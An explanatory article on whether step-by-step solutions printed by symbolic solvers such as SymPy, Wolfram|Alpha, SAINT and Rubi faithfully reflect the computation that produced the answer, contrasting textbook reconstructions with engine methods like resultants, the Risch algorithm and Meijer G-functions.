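# Do step-by-step explanations from symbolic solvers show how the answer was found?

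## What it means for displayed steps to reflect a process

A symbolic solver is a program that works on formulas, equations or logical statements by exact rules. Examples include computer-algebra systems, rule-based tutors for school mathematics, theorem provers and constraint solvers. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by writing text one small piece at a time. Both can print a chain of steps beside an answer. Sometimes these steps show how the program found the answer, as readers naturally assume. In other cases, the program found the answer one way and a separate piece of software then wrote out steps for a different way.

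### One equation, three programs

Take the equation 3x + 2 = 11 and three small programs that solve it.

The balancing program stores the equation in memory as an object with a left side and a right side. It subtracts 2 from both sides, which leaves 3x = 9, then divides both sides by 3, which leaves x = 3.

The formula program solves an equation without ever altering it. Its programmer knew that every equation of the form ax + b = c has the solution x = (c − b)/a, provided a is not zero, and typed that expression in. The program reads a = 3, b = 2 and c = 11 from the equation and evaluates (11 − 2)/3.

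The search program tries whole numbers in order, starting from 0. For 0, 1, 2 and 3, the left side equals 2, 5, 8 and 11 respectively, and the program stops at 3. It has multiplied, added and compared, but not subtracted or divided.

All three programs can print the same two lines, "3x = 9" and "x = 3", because a program can print steps it didn't use to find the answer. Only the balancing program went from one equation to the next as the lines suggest.

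SymPy, a free computer-algebra library for Python, handles linear equations much as the formula program does. Its routine for linear polynomials consists mainly of one stored expression, which divides the negative of the constant term by the coefficient of x. (Our equation would reach it as 3x − 9, with everything moved to one side.) SymPy's general command for solving equations returns a list such as [3], with no working. For systems of equations, an optional setting makes SymPy take the equations one at a time, "as you might 'manually'", instead of using its matrix method, but the user still sees only the solutions.

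When the equation changes to 3x + 2 = 12, the balancing program and the formula program return 10/3, but the search program tries whole numbers forever. Someone who had seen the search program print the two textbook lines for the first equation would have had good reason to expect 10/3 from it too.

### Valid, plausible and faithful

A chain of steps is *valid* if each step follows correctly from the ones before it, regardless of how the program found the answer. An explanation is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, and *faithful* if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. Researchers on expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of the 1970s and 1980s, wanted much the same property and called it fidelity. The two textbook lines are valid whichever program prints them, and anyone who remembers school algebra will find them plausible, but whether they are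 faithful depends on how the program found the answer.

Any one of these properties can hold without the other two. Suppose the search program is given 3x + 2 = 11 and prints "divide by 3 to get x + 2 = 5, then subtract 2 to get x = 3". A hurried reader may find these steps plausible. The line x + 2 = 5 is true of the right answer, but the first step is invalid because dividing by 3 gives x + 2/3 = 11/3. The steps also don't describe the search, since the program did no dividing. If the program instead prints the correct textbook steps for a child who has never seen a letter stand for a number, the steps are valid, but they don't convince the child or describe the search.

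A fourth, faulty program could produce a chain that is only faithful. It ignores the 2, divides 11 by 3 and drops the remainder, which gives 3, the right answer by chance. If it prints exactly those steps, the chain accurately records a bad method, and few readers will accept it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for the reasoning that language models write out, makes the same distinction in the instructions for its automated judge, which allow a chain with a wrong calculation to count as faithful.

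Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about programs that process language. Their example is a system with an added component that writes a justification for each decision and is trained on justifications people wrote. This training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, but it doesn't tie the text to the decision. They also hold that people should not judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who could tell would already understand the system and would not need the explanation. With our equation, for example, the three programs print identical lines, so a reader cannot tell the programs apart by studying the lines.

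In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people passages that language models had written while solving easy arithmetic problems. For a marked sentence, each participant had to pick, from four earlier ones, the single sentence whose removal had led the model to write something different. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. However, in the paper's example item, the correct choice is a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, so the test picks up changes in how the text continues as well as changes in the calculation. The result still suggests that a fluent passage is poor evidence of which steps depended on which.

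If reading an explanation doesn't show whether it reflects the process, another test is needed. Jacovi and Goldberg collected the assumptions behind the tests then in use, without endorsing them, and two of these assumptions fail for symbolic solvers. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that gives different explanations for models with the same predictions is unfaithful. But the balancing program and the formula program can agree on every equation of the form ax + b = c with a unique solution, and good explanations of the two would have to differ. The second assumption is that similar inputs with similar outputs call for similar explanations. In SymPy's routine for quadratic equations, x² − 4 = 0 and x² − 0.001x − 4 = 0 have almost the same roots, but the first goes through a short branch that takes a square root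 directly, while the second goes through the full quadratic formula. Such assumptions are more tempting for a neural network, where behaviour may be most of the available evidence, than for a solver, whose source code one can read.

### Engines, traces and certificates

The *engine* is the part of a system that computes the answer. A *step generator* is a program that writes solution steps, and it may or may not be the engine. In the balancing program, the same code can do both jobs, printing each equation as it produces it. SymPy's solving command is an engine without a step generator. The website Wolfram|Alpha has step generators that use rules meant to mimic how a person would solve the problem.

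A *trace* is an ordered record of the operations a program performed, including those that led nowhere. The search program's trace contains four rounds of multiplying, adding and comparing, three of which failed. The balancing program's trace is also longer than two lines, since the program has to recognise the form of the equation, choose a rule, and simplify 3x + 2 − 2 to 3x. Few people want to read all this. A *pruned trace* is what remains after a person or program removes the dead ends and low-level operations. For the search program, it might be the single line "3 × 3 + 2 = 11, so x = 3".

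A *reconstruction* is an explanation that a separate process builds after the answer is known. When the search program finds 3 and a step generator then works through the equation by balancing, the printed steps are a reconstruction. They may be excellent algebra. Most of the confusion arises because they can look just like a pruned trace from the balancing program.

A *certificate* is data that lets an independent checker confirm an answer without repeating the search for it. The number 3 is its own certificate, since one multiplication, one addition and one comparison confirm that it solves 3x + 2 = 11. Showing that it is the only solution takes a further argument (3x + 2 grows as x grows, so it equals 11 only once). The check does not depend on how the program found 3.

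The last term is *grain*, the size of a displayed step, which can range from a single elementary operation to a whole sub-computation. "Subtract 2 from both sides" is fairly coarse because it combines two changes, from 3x + 2 to 3x on the left and from 11 to 9 on the right. "Solve for x" would be even coarser.

### A working test

Steps are faithful at a given level of detail if each one corresponds to something the engine did, they appear in an order that the engine's dependencies allow, and the answer depended on each of them. This is a working definition for the sections ahead, and none of the works named here states it in this form.

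The balancing program's two printed steps reflect its process because they match two operations it performed, in the order it had to perform them. The subtraction had to come first because the division used its result, 9. Subtracting on the left side and subtracting on the right side don't depend on each other, so a display could show either first. If we pause the program after the subtraction and replace the 9 with 12, it returns 4 instead of 3, which shows that the answer depends on the result of the subtraction.

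The search program's displayed steps do not reflect its process. Nothing the program did corresponds to the line 3x = 9, and changing the 9 in that printed line to a 12 leaves the answer at 3.

The words "at a given grain" are needed because of the formula program. It carried out only the right-hand half of the step "subtract 2 from both sides", because it did not represent the equation as two sides. Its textbook lines are therefore unfaithful at the grain of whole equations, though a display reading "11 − 2 = 9, then 9 ÷ 3 = 3" meets every criterion at the finer grain of arithmetic. The best explanation for this program would probably show the formula and then the numbers substituted into it.

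Overwriting a value can also mislead. Suppose the balancing program checks its result by substitution and tries whole numbers if the check fails. If the 9 is changed to a 12, the program gets 4, rejects it, searches and returns 3. The unchanged answer could suggest that the program never used the subtraction and division, although the original run did get 3 that way. So one has to follow the steps of the altered run as well as check its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in language models, where a second internal route can take over when something blocks the first.

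They also set a stricter standard, under which a faithful explanation has steps that matter to the conclusion, a conclusion that depends on the steps, no critical cause left out, and sound reasoning. They call these four conditions jointly necessary, but add that soundness is not strictly required because a model can itself reason wrongly. The working test drops soundness, which means the same as validity, because requiring it would make a faithful account of the faulty program impossible.

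Displayed steps can pass the working test and still be incomplete. The search program's line "3 × 3 + 2 = 11, so x = 3" passes, but it leaves out the three failed trials, and the program would have stopped at 2 if that trial had succeeded. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such omission is a different fault from misreporting, because a short narrative of a large computation always loses something. That seems right, provided the explanation mentions the loss. A verdict on displayed steps should therefore cover both whether they are faithful and what they leave out.

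Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness with a grade of how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. They reason that an explanation approximates a process, so the two will differ on some inputs, and a critic who needs only one counterexample will always find it. Their premise that explanations are approximations is weaker for symbolic solvers, since a full trace can exactly record the operations at its level of detail. It applies more strongly once someone prunes the trace to make it readable. Grading by region also suits solvers, because a system might print its engine's own steps for linear equations and a reconstruction for integrals.

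Language models add another difficulty to the test. A model's *chain of thought* is the intermediate text it writes before its final answer, and the model reads that text as it continues. The chain can therefore help produce the answer as well as display steps, and finding out how much the answer depends on it requires experiments that overwrite the text.

### Who wants to know

For a student who wants to learn a method, the displayed steps often don't need to be faithful. The textbook steps teach a procedure that works on 3x + 2 = 12 and any similar equation, and it does the student no harm that the program found its answer by search. The steps must still be valid and at a level of detail the student can follow. A faithful trace of the search would be a worse lesson than the textbook steps.

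The order of importance changes for a developer looking for a fault. Given 3x + 5 = 11, the faulty program again ignores the constant, divides 11 by 3 and returns 3 instead of 2. If a separate step generator prints "3x = 6, x = 2" beside that answer, the mismatch shows that something is wrong but not where. On the original equation the steps and the answer matched, so the developer would have seen no sign of a fault. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case with more at stake, in which a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The written explanation reports no obstacles ahead, and the engineers repair the wrong thing.

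Someone deciding whether to trust the system may be asking about one answer or about the next thousand. A certificate can be enough for one answer. Substituting the solution into 3x + 2 = 11, for example, is better evidence that it is correct than any explanation. To trust the next thousand, the person needs to know how the engine works and where it fails, and a plausible reconstruction of its steps can do real damage. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

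Explanations can also help people make better decisions without showing how the answer was found. The same paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

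## Computer-algebra systems that solve the problem a second time to write the steps

Integrating a function means finding an antiderivative, a second function whose derivative is the first. Differentiation takes only a short list of mechanical rules. Integration is harder, so calculus students learn a collection of techniques and, with practice, a sense of which one to try. Computer-algebra systems mostly use more general methods that look nothing like the ones in a calculus course. When such a system also offers a step-by-step solution, it often solves the integral again with the student's techniques and prints that second solution.

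### One integral by two routes

Take ∫ dx/(x³ + x). The textbook route begins by factoring the denominator into x(x² + 1) and looking for constants A, B and C that satisfy

1/(x³ + x) = A/x + (Bx + C)/(x² + 1).

Multiplying by the denominator gives 1 = A(x² + 1) + (Bx + C)x, and comparing the coefficients of each power of x gives A = 1, B = −1 and C = 0. The integrand in partial fractions is therefore 1/x − x/(x² + 1). The first fraction integrates to ln|x|, and the substitution u = x² + 1 gives ½ ln(x² + 1) for the second. The answer is ln|x| − ½ ln(x² + 1), plus any constant.

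Most calculus texts teach this method, but Bronstein (2000), in *Symbolic Integration Tutorial*, a guide to the algorithms behind computer-algebra systems, advises against using it in practice. The trouble is the factoring. Although x³ + x factors at sight, x³ + x + 1 has a single real root near −0.682 and no rational factors. A program that integrated (3x² + 1)/(x³ + x + 1) by partial fractions would have to find that root and carry it through the whole calculation, only for it to disappear from the answer, ln|x³ + x + 1|. (A student who noticed that the numerator is the derivative of the denominator would get there in one line.)

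Rothstein and Trager independently found a way to avoid the factoring. If D is the denominator x³ + x and D′ is its derivative, 3x² + 1, then close to a root α of D the integrand behaves like 1/(D′(α)(x − α)), so ln(x − α) appears in the answer with coefficient 1/D′(α). A number z is therefore one of these coefficients exactly when 1 − zD′ and D share a root. To find the values of z without finding the roots, the engine computes the *resultant* of the two polynomials, an expression in their coefficients that equals zero exactly when they share a root.

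It can do this by repeated division, much as Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Dividing x³ + x by 1 − z(3x² + 1) leaves the remainder (1 + 2z)x/(3z). Dividing 1 − z(3x² + 1) by that remainder leaves 1 − z. Collecting the factors gives the resultant (1 − z)(1 + 2z)², whose roots, 1 and −½, are the coefficients of the logarithms.

The engine then finds each logarithm's argument by computing the greatest common divisor of x³ + x and 1 − z(3x² + 1). When z = 1, the second polynomial is −3x², so the divisor is x. When z = −½, it is (3/2)(x² + 1), so the divisor is x² + 1. The result is ln x − ½ ln(x² + 1).

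Lazard, Rioboo and Trager later refined the method to avoid even this work, by taking the arguments from the division already done. The root 1 occurs once in the resultant, so its argument is the remainder of degree one, which is a constant times x. The root −½ occurs twice, so its argument is the polynomial of degree two.

The two answers agree, although the engine's has ln x where the textbook's has ln|x|. For negative x, the engine's logarithm is a complex number that differs from ln|x| by a constant, so both have the same derivative. The two methods have little in common. The engine never formed 1/x − x/(x² + 1), and changing that printed line to 1/x − 2x/(x² + 1) would not change the engine's answer. By the working test, the textbook steps are valid but unfaithful to this engine.

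A larger example from *Integrals*, the integration chapter of SymPy's documentation, shows what the engine's own steps look like. The integrand is 36/(x⁵ − 2x⁴ − 2x³ + 4x² + x − 2), whose denominator factors as (x − 2)(x − 1)²(x + 1)². A student would set up partial fractions with five unknown constants. SymPy instead starts by splitting off (12x + 6)/(x² − 1), which is already part of the answer, leaving 12/(x² − x − 2) to integrate. Its logarithm routine then returns two polynomials, x − 3t/8 − ½ and −t² + 16. Setting the second to zero gives t = 4 or t = −4, and substituting these into the first gives x − 2 and x + 1. The rest of the answer is therefore 4 ln(x − 2) − 4 ln(x + 1). The steps are short and correct, but a student would need a course in algebra to see why they work.

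### Risch's algorithm and Meijer G-functions

Quotients of polynomials are comparatively easy to integrate. Elementary functions also include roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions, nested to any depth. Around 1970, Risch found an algorithm that decides, in a finite number of steps, whether an elementary function has an elementary antiderivative, and finds it if so. This disproved Hardy's 1916 view that "there is reason to suppose that no such method can be given".

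In outline, the algorithm treats an exponential or logarithm in the integrand as a new variable with a known derivative. The integrand becomes a quotient of polynomials in that variable, and the algorithm applies generalised versions of the methods above, one layer of nesting at a time. This involves solving equations for unknown functions. For x·eˣ, for instance, any elementary antiderivative must have the form v·eˣ, where v is a quotient of polynomials in x. The derivative of v·eˣ is (v′ + v)eˣ, so v must satisfy v′ + v = x, and v = x − 1 does.

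For e^(−x²), the same reasoning leads to v′ − 2xv = 1. If v is a nonzero polynomial, 2xv has a higher degree than v′ or 1, so nothing can cancel its leading term. If v has a denominator that vanishes somewhere, v′ grows faster near that point than the other terms. No v works, so e^(−x²) has no elementary antiderivative. Trying substitution and integration by parts could never establish this, because their failure doesn't rule out other methods.

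A student could follow a trace as short as these, but it would teach them to compare coefficients when the course is meant to teach integration by parts. With several nested functions, the equations for v themselves contain exponentials and logarithms, so the trace is longer. In a discussion thread for users of Mathematica, a commercial computer-algebra system, someone asked how to show a solution's steps (*Displaying the solution step by step in Wolfram Mathematica* (2008)). David Bailey replied that a trace would be "incomprehensible, and not resemble a human calculation in any way". Nikolaus Rath thought it would help only someone debugging or optimising Mathematica itself. These are users' impressions, but anyone with Mathematica can check them by running a command that another participant posted to print a trace.

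The other widely used method uses the Meijer G-function, a very general function with lists of parameters. With particular parameters, it becomes an exponential, a sine, a Bessel function or one of many other functions. A known formula gives the integral, from zero to infinity, of a product of two G-functions. The engine looks up how to write the integrand in terms of G-functions, puts the parameters into the formula and translates the result back into familiar functions. SymPy's account of the method has sections on table lookups and on several sets of convergence conditions, which determine when the formula holds.

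In an example from its documentation, SymPy integrates xᵃe⁻ˣ from zero to infinity and returns Γ(a + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, if the real part of a is greater than −1. With a = 2, the value is Γ(3) = 2. A student would integrate by parts twice, find the antiderivative −(x² + 2x + 2)e⁻ˣ and subtract its values at the two limits, which also gives 2. When a limit is infinite, SymPy first tries the G-function method, which doesn't need an antiderivative, so steps that find one and substitute the limits would describe a calculation that SymPy didn't do.

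### Wolfram|Alpha

Wolfram, the company behind Mathematica and Wolfram|Alpha, explained in a 2017 blog post why it doesn't produce the displayed steps by tracing the algorithm the system used. Tracing would work in theory, the company wrote, but the Wolfram Language, which underlies both products, mostly relies on faster and more sophisticated algorithms that nobody would carry out by hand. For an integral, it wrote, the system is most likely using the Risch algorithm or Meijer G-functions. The displayed steps come from heuristics of the kind a person would try, such as looking for a substitution or integrating by parts.

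The post introduces an example as a way to see "how one could find the answer", which accurately describes a reconstruction. The words "most likely" also matter, because Wolfram was describing integrals in general and did not identify the method used for any particular one.

The programmer who wrote the step-by-step integrator recounts its history in Wolfram's *New Methods for Computing Algebraic Integrals* (2021). The project began in 2004 as a set of pattern-matching rules written in Mathematica, and the programmer later joined the company to work mainly on Wolfram|Alpha. The integrator used about 350 rules and could solve more than 99% of the integrals in calculus textbooks. In 2021 it was still computing many integrals. Mathematica also had a nearly complete implementation of the Risch algorithm for exponentials and logarithms, so Wolfram had two separate programs that could integrate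 many of the same functions. (The part of the algorithm that deals with roots is much more complex, and no computer-algebra system had fully implemented it by then.)

SAINT, a program that James Slagle wrote at MIT in 1961, solved integrals about as well as a good first-year student and used many of the same heuristics, so a student would have recognised its methods. Once engines moved on to other algorithms, anyone who wanted readable steps had to write a separate program of the older, human-style kind alongside the engine.

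For our integral, Wolfram|Alpha's steps would probably start from the partial fractions 1/x − x/(x² + 1), whatever the engine had done. Wolfram|Alpha's *Step-by-Step Math* (2009) lists Bernoulli's algorithm for rational integration among the step programs' methods, and Bronstein traces the partial-fraction method to Newton, Leibniz and Bernoulli.

Wolfram gave derivatives as the exception. The Wolfram Language computes most first-order derivatives by repeatedly applying a large table of identities, much as a person does, so a trace of the computation would be readable. The derivative steps shown on the site may not be such a trace, however. In November 2010, users commenting on the 2009 post reported that Wolfram|Alpha still gave correct derivatives, for example of (x − 3)/(4x + 2), but had stopped showing the steps. Staff replied that they were working to restore them. The cause could have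 been a fault in the display or in a separate program that writes the steps. Even if the program is separate, its steps may well match the engine's at the level of "apply the quotient rule", since both use the same identities.

The 2017 post also announced steps that readers can expand for more detail. For the local maxima and minima of x³ − 10x + 1, the main steps outline the method, and some expand to show how to carry out that part, such as finding the derivative or its roots. The added detail belongs to the same human-style solution, so it reveals nothing more about what the engine did. Wolfram's reviewers, a team of PhDs, checked the solutions for accuracy, readability and teaching value. The stated criteria did not include agreement with the engine, a reasonable choice for a homework tool.

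### Definite integrals and continuity

A definite integral is the area under a curve between two limits. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, it equals the antiderivative's value at the upper limit minus its value at the lower limit. Hurst (2014) explained in *Step-by-step Solutions for Definite Integrals in Wolfram|Alpha* that when the developers added steps for definite integrals, they reused the existing steps for antiderivatives and then applied this theorem.

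The theorem has conditions, which the program must check. Before integrating, it looks for points where the function is discontinuous and splits the range there. Without this check, the steps for 1/x² from −1 to 1 would take the antiderivative −1/x, subtract its values and arrive at −2, a negative area under a curve that is positive everywhere. (The true area is infinite.)

A subtler problem arises when the function is continuous but the antiderivative jumps. For 1/(2 + cos x), the substitution t = tan(x/2) leads to the antiderivative (2/√3) arctan(tan(x/2)/√3). This is zero at both x = 0 and x = 2π, so carelessly applying the theorem gives an area of zero between those points. The area must be positive, because the curve never falls below 1/3. The antiderivative jumps at x = π, where tan(x/2) is undefined. Splitting the range there gives π/√3 for each half, for a correct total of 2π/√3,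 or about 3.63. Hurst describes how the program detects a discontinuous antiderivative and splits the range in the same way. In *Algorithms for Indefinite and Definite Integration in Maple*, Geddes also raises practical problems with applying the theorem in another commercial system.

SymPy's source code contains a different repair. After finding an antiderivative, SymPy searches it for arctangents that contain a tangent and adds to each a staircase function that rises by π wherever the arctangent drops by π. In the example above, the staircase rises once between 0 and 2π, which adds (2/√3)π and gives the correct area. A student would split the range instead, which is also valid, but a display that showed a split next to SymPy's result would again describe work that SymPy had not done.

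### SymPy

We can examine the relation between engine and steps more closely in SymPy because its source is public. The function `integral_steps` takes an integrand and returns nested rules. For eˣ/(1 + e²ˣ), the outer rule substitutes u = eˣ, and the rule inside it integrates 1/(u² + 1) to an arctangent. The website SymPy Gamma turns these rules into a written explanation.

According to SymPy's source, a companion function, `manualintegrate`, computes the antiderivative by evaluating the rules that `integral_steps` returns. In the example, it evaluates the inner rule to get arctan(u), then replaces u with eˣ and returns arctan(eˣ). If we change the numerator stored in the inner rule from 1 to 2 before evaluation, `manualintegrate` returns 2 arctan(eˣ). The rules therefore take part in the computation, so the steps are faithful to this call by the working test.

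The rules that `integral_steps` returns are a trace of its work, but they leave out the candidate substitutions it rejected. While looking for a substitution, it tests one candidate expression after another and rejects any that fails to remove x from the integrand or would turn a quotient of polynomials into a quotient of higher degree.

Some rules also leave out steps, such as the rule for the square root of a quadratic. It counts as a single step, but to evaluate it, SymPy builds and evaluates another rule that the output doesn't show. If `integral_steps` finds several ways to solve an integral, it can return them all as alternatives, but `manualintegrate` evaluates only the first. A display that listed every alternative as part of the solution would therefore include steps the answer didn't depend on.

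Most people who use SymPy call neither of these functions. They call `integrate`, which tries several methods until one succeeds. The documentation puts `manualintegrate` second to last, just before a simplified version of the Risch algorithm that can find antiderivatives but can't prove that none exists. The code does things in a different order. For an ordinary antiderivative, with no optional settings, it runs as follows:

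1. If the integrand is a polynomial, integrate it directly.
2. Otherwise, try the Risch algorithm on the whole integrand. (SymPy implements only part of the algorithm.)
3. If that fails, split the integrand into its separate terms. For each term, try the rule for powers of ax + b, then the routine for quotients of polynomials, then patterns for trigonometric functions, then two routines for specialised functions that model impulses and sudden changes.
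4. If none of these applies, try the Risch algorithm again on that term, then the simplified version, then Meijer G-functions, and only then `manualintegrate`.
5. If everything has failed on an integrand with a single term, try expanding it, and start again if it becomes a sum.

So `manualintegrate` comes last, after the simplified Risch algorithm. The description in the source code also differs from the code on a point that affects our worked integral. The code passes quotients of polynomials directly to the main algorithm, which is based on resultants, but the description mentions a partial-fraction routine that prepares them first. That routine would make the textbook line 1/x − x/(x² + 1) a real step of the computation, so someone who relied on the description would wrongly judge the textbook steps to be partly faithful.

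Whether the output of `integral_steps` shows how an answer was found therefore depends on the call that produced the answer. It shows how `manualintegrate` found arctan(eˣ). It also shows how `integrate` found an answer if the user set `manual=True`, which restricts the program to this one method, except for the staircase repair described above, which happens afterwards and has no rule of its own. For a default call to `integrate`, the steps show how the answer was found only if every method tried before `manualintegrate` failed. Even then, part of the answer may come from other methods, because `integrate` passes them whatever part of the integral the rules can't solve.

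Steps from a separate program can also match the engine's method, even though they don't record it. For (x² + 3)², `integral_steps` expands the square to x⁴ + 6x² + 9 and integrates the three terms separately. The default `integrate` converts the integrand to a polynomial and integrates that, without using `integral_steps`. Both programs expand the square and then raise each power by one, because the textbook method for polynomials also works well for a machine. The displayed steps therefore describe the engine's work quite well in outline.

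One part of SymPy, its routine for Laplace transforms, can show directly how it found an answer. Engineers use these transforms to solve differential equations. The routine works by applying rules, and a debugging option shows which ones it applied, numbered after a published set of tables. This is close to what a Wolfram|Alpha user requested in 2012, when they asked for Laplace steps, "at least providing table used".

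### Trying the readable rules first

The mismatch in SymPy's default call comes largely from the order in which it tries its methods. A system could instead try its human-readable rules first and use other algorithms only for problems the rules can't solve. According to SciML's documentation, the Julia package *SymbolicIntegration.jl* does this by default, with a Risch method as the fallback. An option makes the rule-based method print the rules it applies, so when the rules succeed, the user can see how the package reached its answer.

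A more general manual from the same organisation, SciML's *Symbolic Integrals*, puts the number of rules at over 3,400 and gives the opposite order, with Risch first and the rules as a fallback. The package's own page is probably more reliable because it states the default behaviour explicitly, but the disagreement matters in practice. Both sources use the example (x³ + x² + x + 2)/(x⁴ + 3x² + 2), which integrates to ½ ln(x² + 2) + arctan x. According to the general manual, an integrand like this typically goes to Risch, while according to the package's page, the rules are tried first. Either method could have produced the answer, so a user can't tell from it which one was used. A user who needs to know can name the method in the call.

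The documentation for MathLive's *Integration Rules* describes a similar arrangement, in which the program tries a set of rules before its built-in method and can show those rules as textbook steps. Rubi, which has over 6,700 rules, can also show the ones it uses.

David Scherfgen's Integral Calculator, a free website, computes the answer and the steps separately. Maxima, an open-source computer-algebra system, finds the answer, in many cases with the Risch algorithm, which Scherfgen describes as hard for people to understand. A second program, the step generator, has more than 17,000 lines. It applies fixed rules to integrands of a known form, such as partial fractions for quotients of polynomials or integration by parts for certain products, and tries various substitutions and transformations on others. Scherfgen wrote it in Maxima's own programming language, so both computations run inside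 the same system. For 1/(x³ + x), the step generator's rule is to use partial fractions, whatever method Maxima used to find the answer.

### Where the two-route design breaks

When the engine can solve a problem that the step generator can't, the user gets an answer with no steps. In October 2010, a Wolfram|Alpha user reported a correct value for the limit of (sin x/x)^(1/x²) as x approaches 0, with a message that step-by-step results were unavailable. The following January, another user reported the same for the integral of 3ˣ/(4 − 9ˣ), having got a different answer by hand and wanting to find the mistake. The Wolfram|Alpha team replied that the site didn't yet show steps for every function. This integral can be solved with a first-year method, the substitution u = 3ˣ, so the steps were missing because of gaps in the generator's rules at the time. Wolfram has greatly extended its coverage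 since then.

SymPy has had similar gaps. *Manual Integrate cannot do (1/cos(x)) dx*, a SymPy report from 2024 or earlier, describes a standard textbook integral for which `integral_steps` returned only a "don't know" rule. The code contained a rule for this case, but according to the person who reported the fault, it never ran because the program treated a successful match as a failure. One participant was open to adding a table of known integrals. The person who reported the fault doubted that a bigger table would help, because `manualintegrate` is meant to show how to integrate by hand from a few basic antiderivatives. A table would let it solve more integrals, but the steps for those would amount to looking up the answer.

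Better rules can close such gaps, but they can't do much to show that a function has no elementary antiderivative. SymPy's Risch routine can prove this for xˣ, for example, and it reports the result by returning the integral unevaluated. `manualintegrate` also leaves an integral unevaluated when it runs out of rules. The two results can look identical on the screen, although the first means that no elementary antiderivative exists and the second means only that the routine didn't find one. The textbook techniques have no step that would tell a student which is the case.

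The two routes can also give answers that look different, and the simplest cause is the constant of integration. SymPy's trigonometric routine integrates sin x cos x to ½ sin² x, while a student who substitutes u = cos x gets −½ cos² x. Both are right, because they differ only by a constant, ½. The user with 3ˣ/(4 − 9ˣ) may also have had two equivalent answers that looked different, and the missing steps could have shown that they matched.

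SymPy's documentation contains a more striking pair. For eˣ/(1 + e²ˣ), `manualintegrate` returns arctan(eˣ), but `integrate` returns a sum over the roots of 4z² + 1 = 0, with a term z·ln(2z + eˣ) for each root z. The roots are i/2 and −i/2, where i is the square root of −1. Written out, the answer is

(i/2) ln(eˣ + i) − (i/2) ln(eˣ − i),

which for real x equals arctan(eˣ) − π/2. A student who saw the arctangent steps beside this expression would reasonably conclude that one of them was wrong. The odd form is also informative. After the substitution u = eˣ, the integrand is 1/(u² + 1), and the resultant of u² + 1 and 1 − 2zu is 4z² + 1, the polynomial in SymPy's answer. This is strong evidence that the engine used resultants, and it comes from the answer itself, with no help from the steps.

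The third weakness is that when the engine makes a mistake, correct steps from a separate generator show that something is wrong but not where, as with the faulty program that returned 3 for 3x + 5 = 11. If a fault in the resultant code changed the ½ in the answer to our worked integral to ¼, the step generator would still print correct partial fractions, and none of its steps would involve a resultant.

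The nearest documented case is less clear-cut. In March 2015 a reader of Hurst's post reported evaluating Wolfram|Alpha's antiderivative of sin² x/(1 + k cos x)³ between two limits and getting a different result from the site's definite integral over the same range. The definite integral agreed with the reader's separate numerical calculation. Nobody posted an explanation, but the likely cause is a jump in the antiderivative, like the one for 1/(2 + cos x). If so, the antiderivative was correct on either side of the jump and the engine made no error. Every line of the steps deriving it could have been correct, with no warning about the jump.

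SymPy's programmers warn in a source-code comment that if the G-function method has failed on a definite integral with an infinite limit, the related method for antiderivatives may still return something, but "the answer is likely to be nonsensical". According to the comment, the program therefore switches G-function methods off at this point. But the code that follows passes the user's original setting to the next call, and by default that setting leaves those methods available. A programmer can find this error by reading the integration engine's code or tracing a call, but not from the output of `integral_steps`, whose rules for the same integral would not use G-functions.

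## Solvers whose displayed steps are the steps they took

When an engine already works by rules that a reader could follow, it can record each rule as it applies it. A shortened form of that record can serve as the explanation, so no second program is needed to produce one. James Slagle's SAINT worked by such rules in 1961, and a few later programs have done the same, although most engines now use other algorithms. The steps these programs display are generally the steps they took, but only down to a certain level of detail, and they often do a good deal of work below that level that the reader never sees.

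### SAINT and its tree of goals

SAINT treated each integral as a goal and tried to replace it with easier goals. It first compared the integrand with a list of standard forms, such as powers of x, whose integrals it could write down at once. If none matched, it transformed the integrand. Some transformations, such as taking a constant outside the integral or splitting a sum into its terms, are almost always a good idea. Slagle called these algorithm-like, and SAINT applied them whenever it could. Others, such as substitution or integration by parts, may lead to an easier or harder integral. Slagle called these heuristic, and SAINT kept the results of several as alternatives.

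SAINT's goals formed a tree. After splitting a sum, it had to solve every branch, but after trying two substitutions it needed only one to work. It estimated each goal's difficulty from how deeply the functions in it were nested, and started with the shallowest.

One of Slagle's examples was ∫ x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2) dx. Substituting x = sin y turns the integrand into sin⁴y/cos⁴y, and there are several ways to go on. One is to substitute t = tan(y/2), which gives the unpleasant 32t⁴/((1 + t²)(1 − t²)⁴). Another is to rewrite the integrand as tan⁴y and substitute z = tan y. This leaves z⁴/(1 + z²), which division turns into z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²), and all three terms are easy to integrate. The result is z³/3 − z + arctan z. Undoing the two substitutions gives

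⅓ tan³(arcsin x) − tan(arcsin x) + arcsin x.

A program has to go back up the successful branch and undo each substitution to turn the three solved terms into an answer in x. The lines of the solution are therefore part of the computation, so changing 1/(1 + z²) to 2/(1 + z²) would change the answer. But they leave out the half-angle substitution and any other goal that the program opened and abandoned. A student can learn from them how to solve the integral, but not how many other approaches looked just as promising.

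Slagle reported in *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus* that SAINT solved 52 of the 54 MIT problems he gave it, taking two minutes each on average on an IBM 7090 mainframe. In *Symbolic Integration* (1967), Moses described a successor, SIN, which had several more methods and could solve integrals nearly as hard as those in the larger printed tables. SIN relied less on trying alternatives and more on recognising from the integrand's form which method would work.

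### Rubi

Rubi, a rule-based integrator, takes this idea much further. It had 1,377 rules in 2010 and now has over 6,700. Albert Rich, a co-author of the older computer-algebra system Derive, began it around 2007 and worked on it largely alone. Rubi runs inside Mathematica but doesn't use Mathematica's own integrator.

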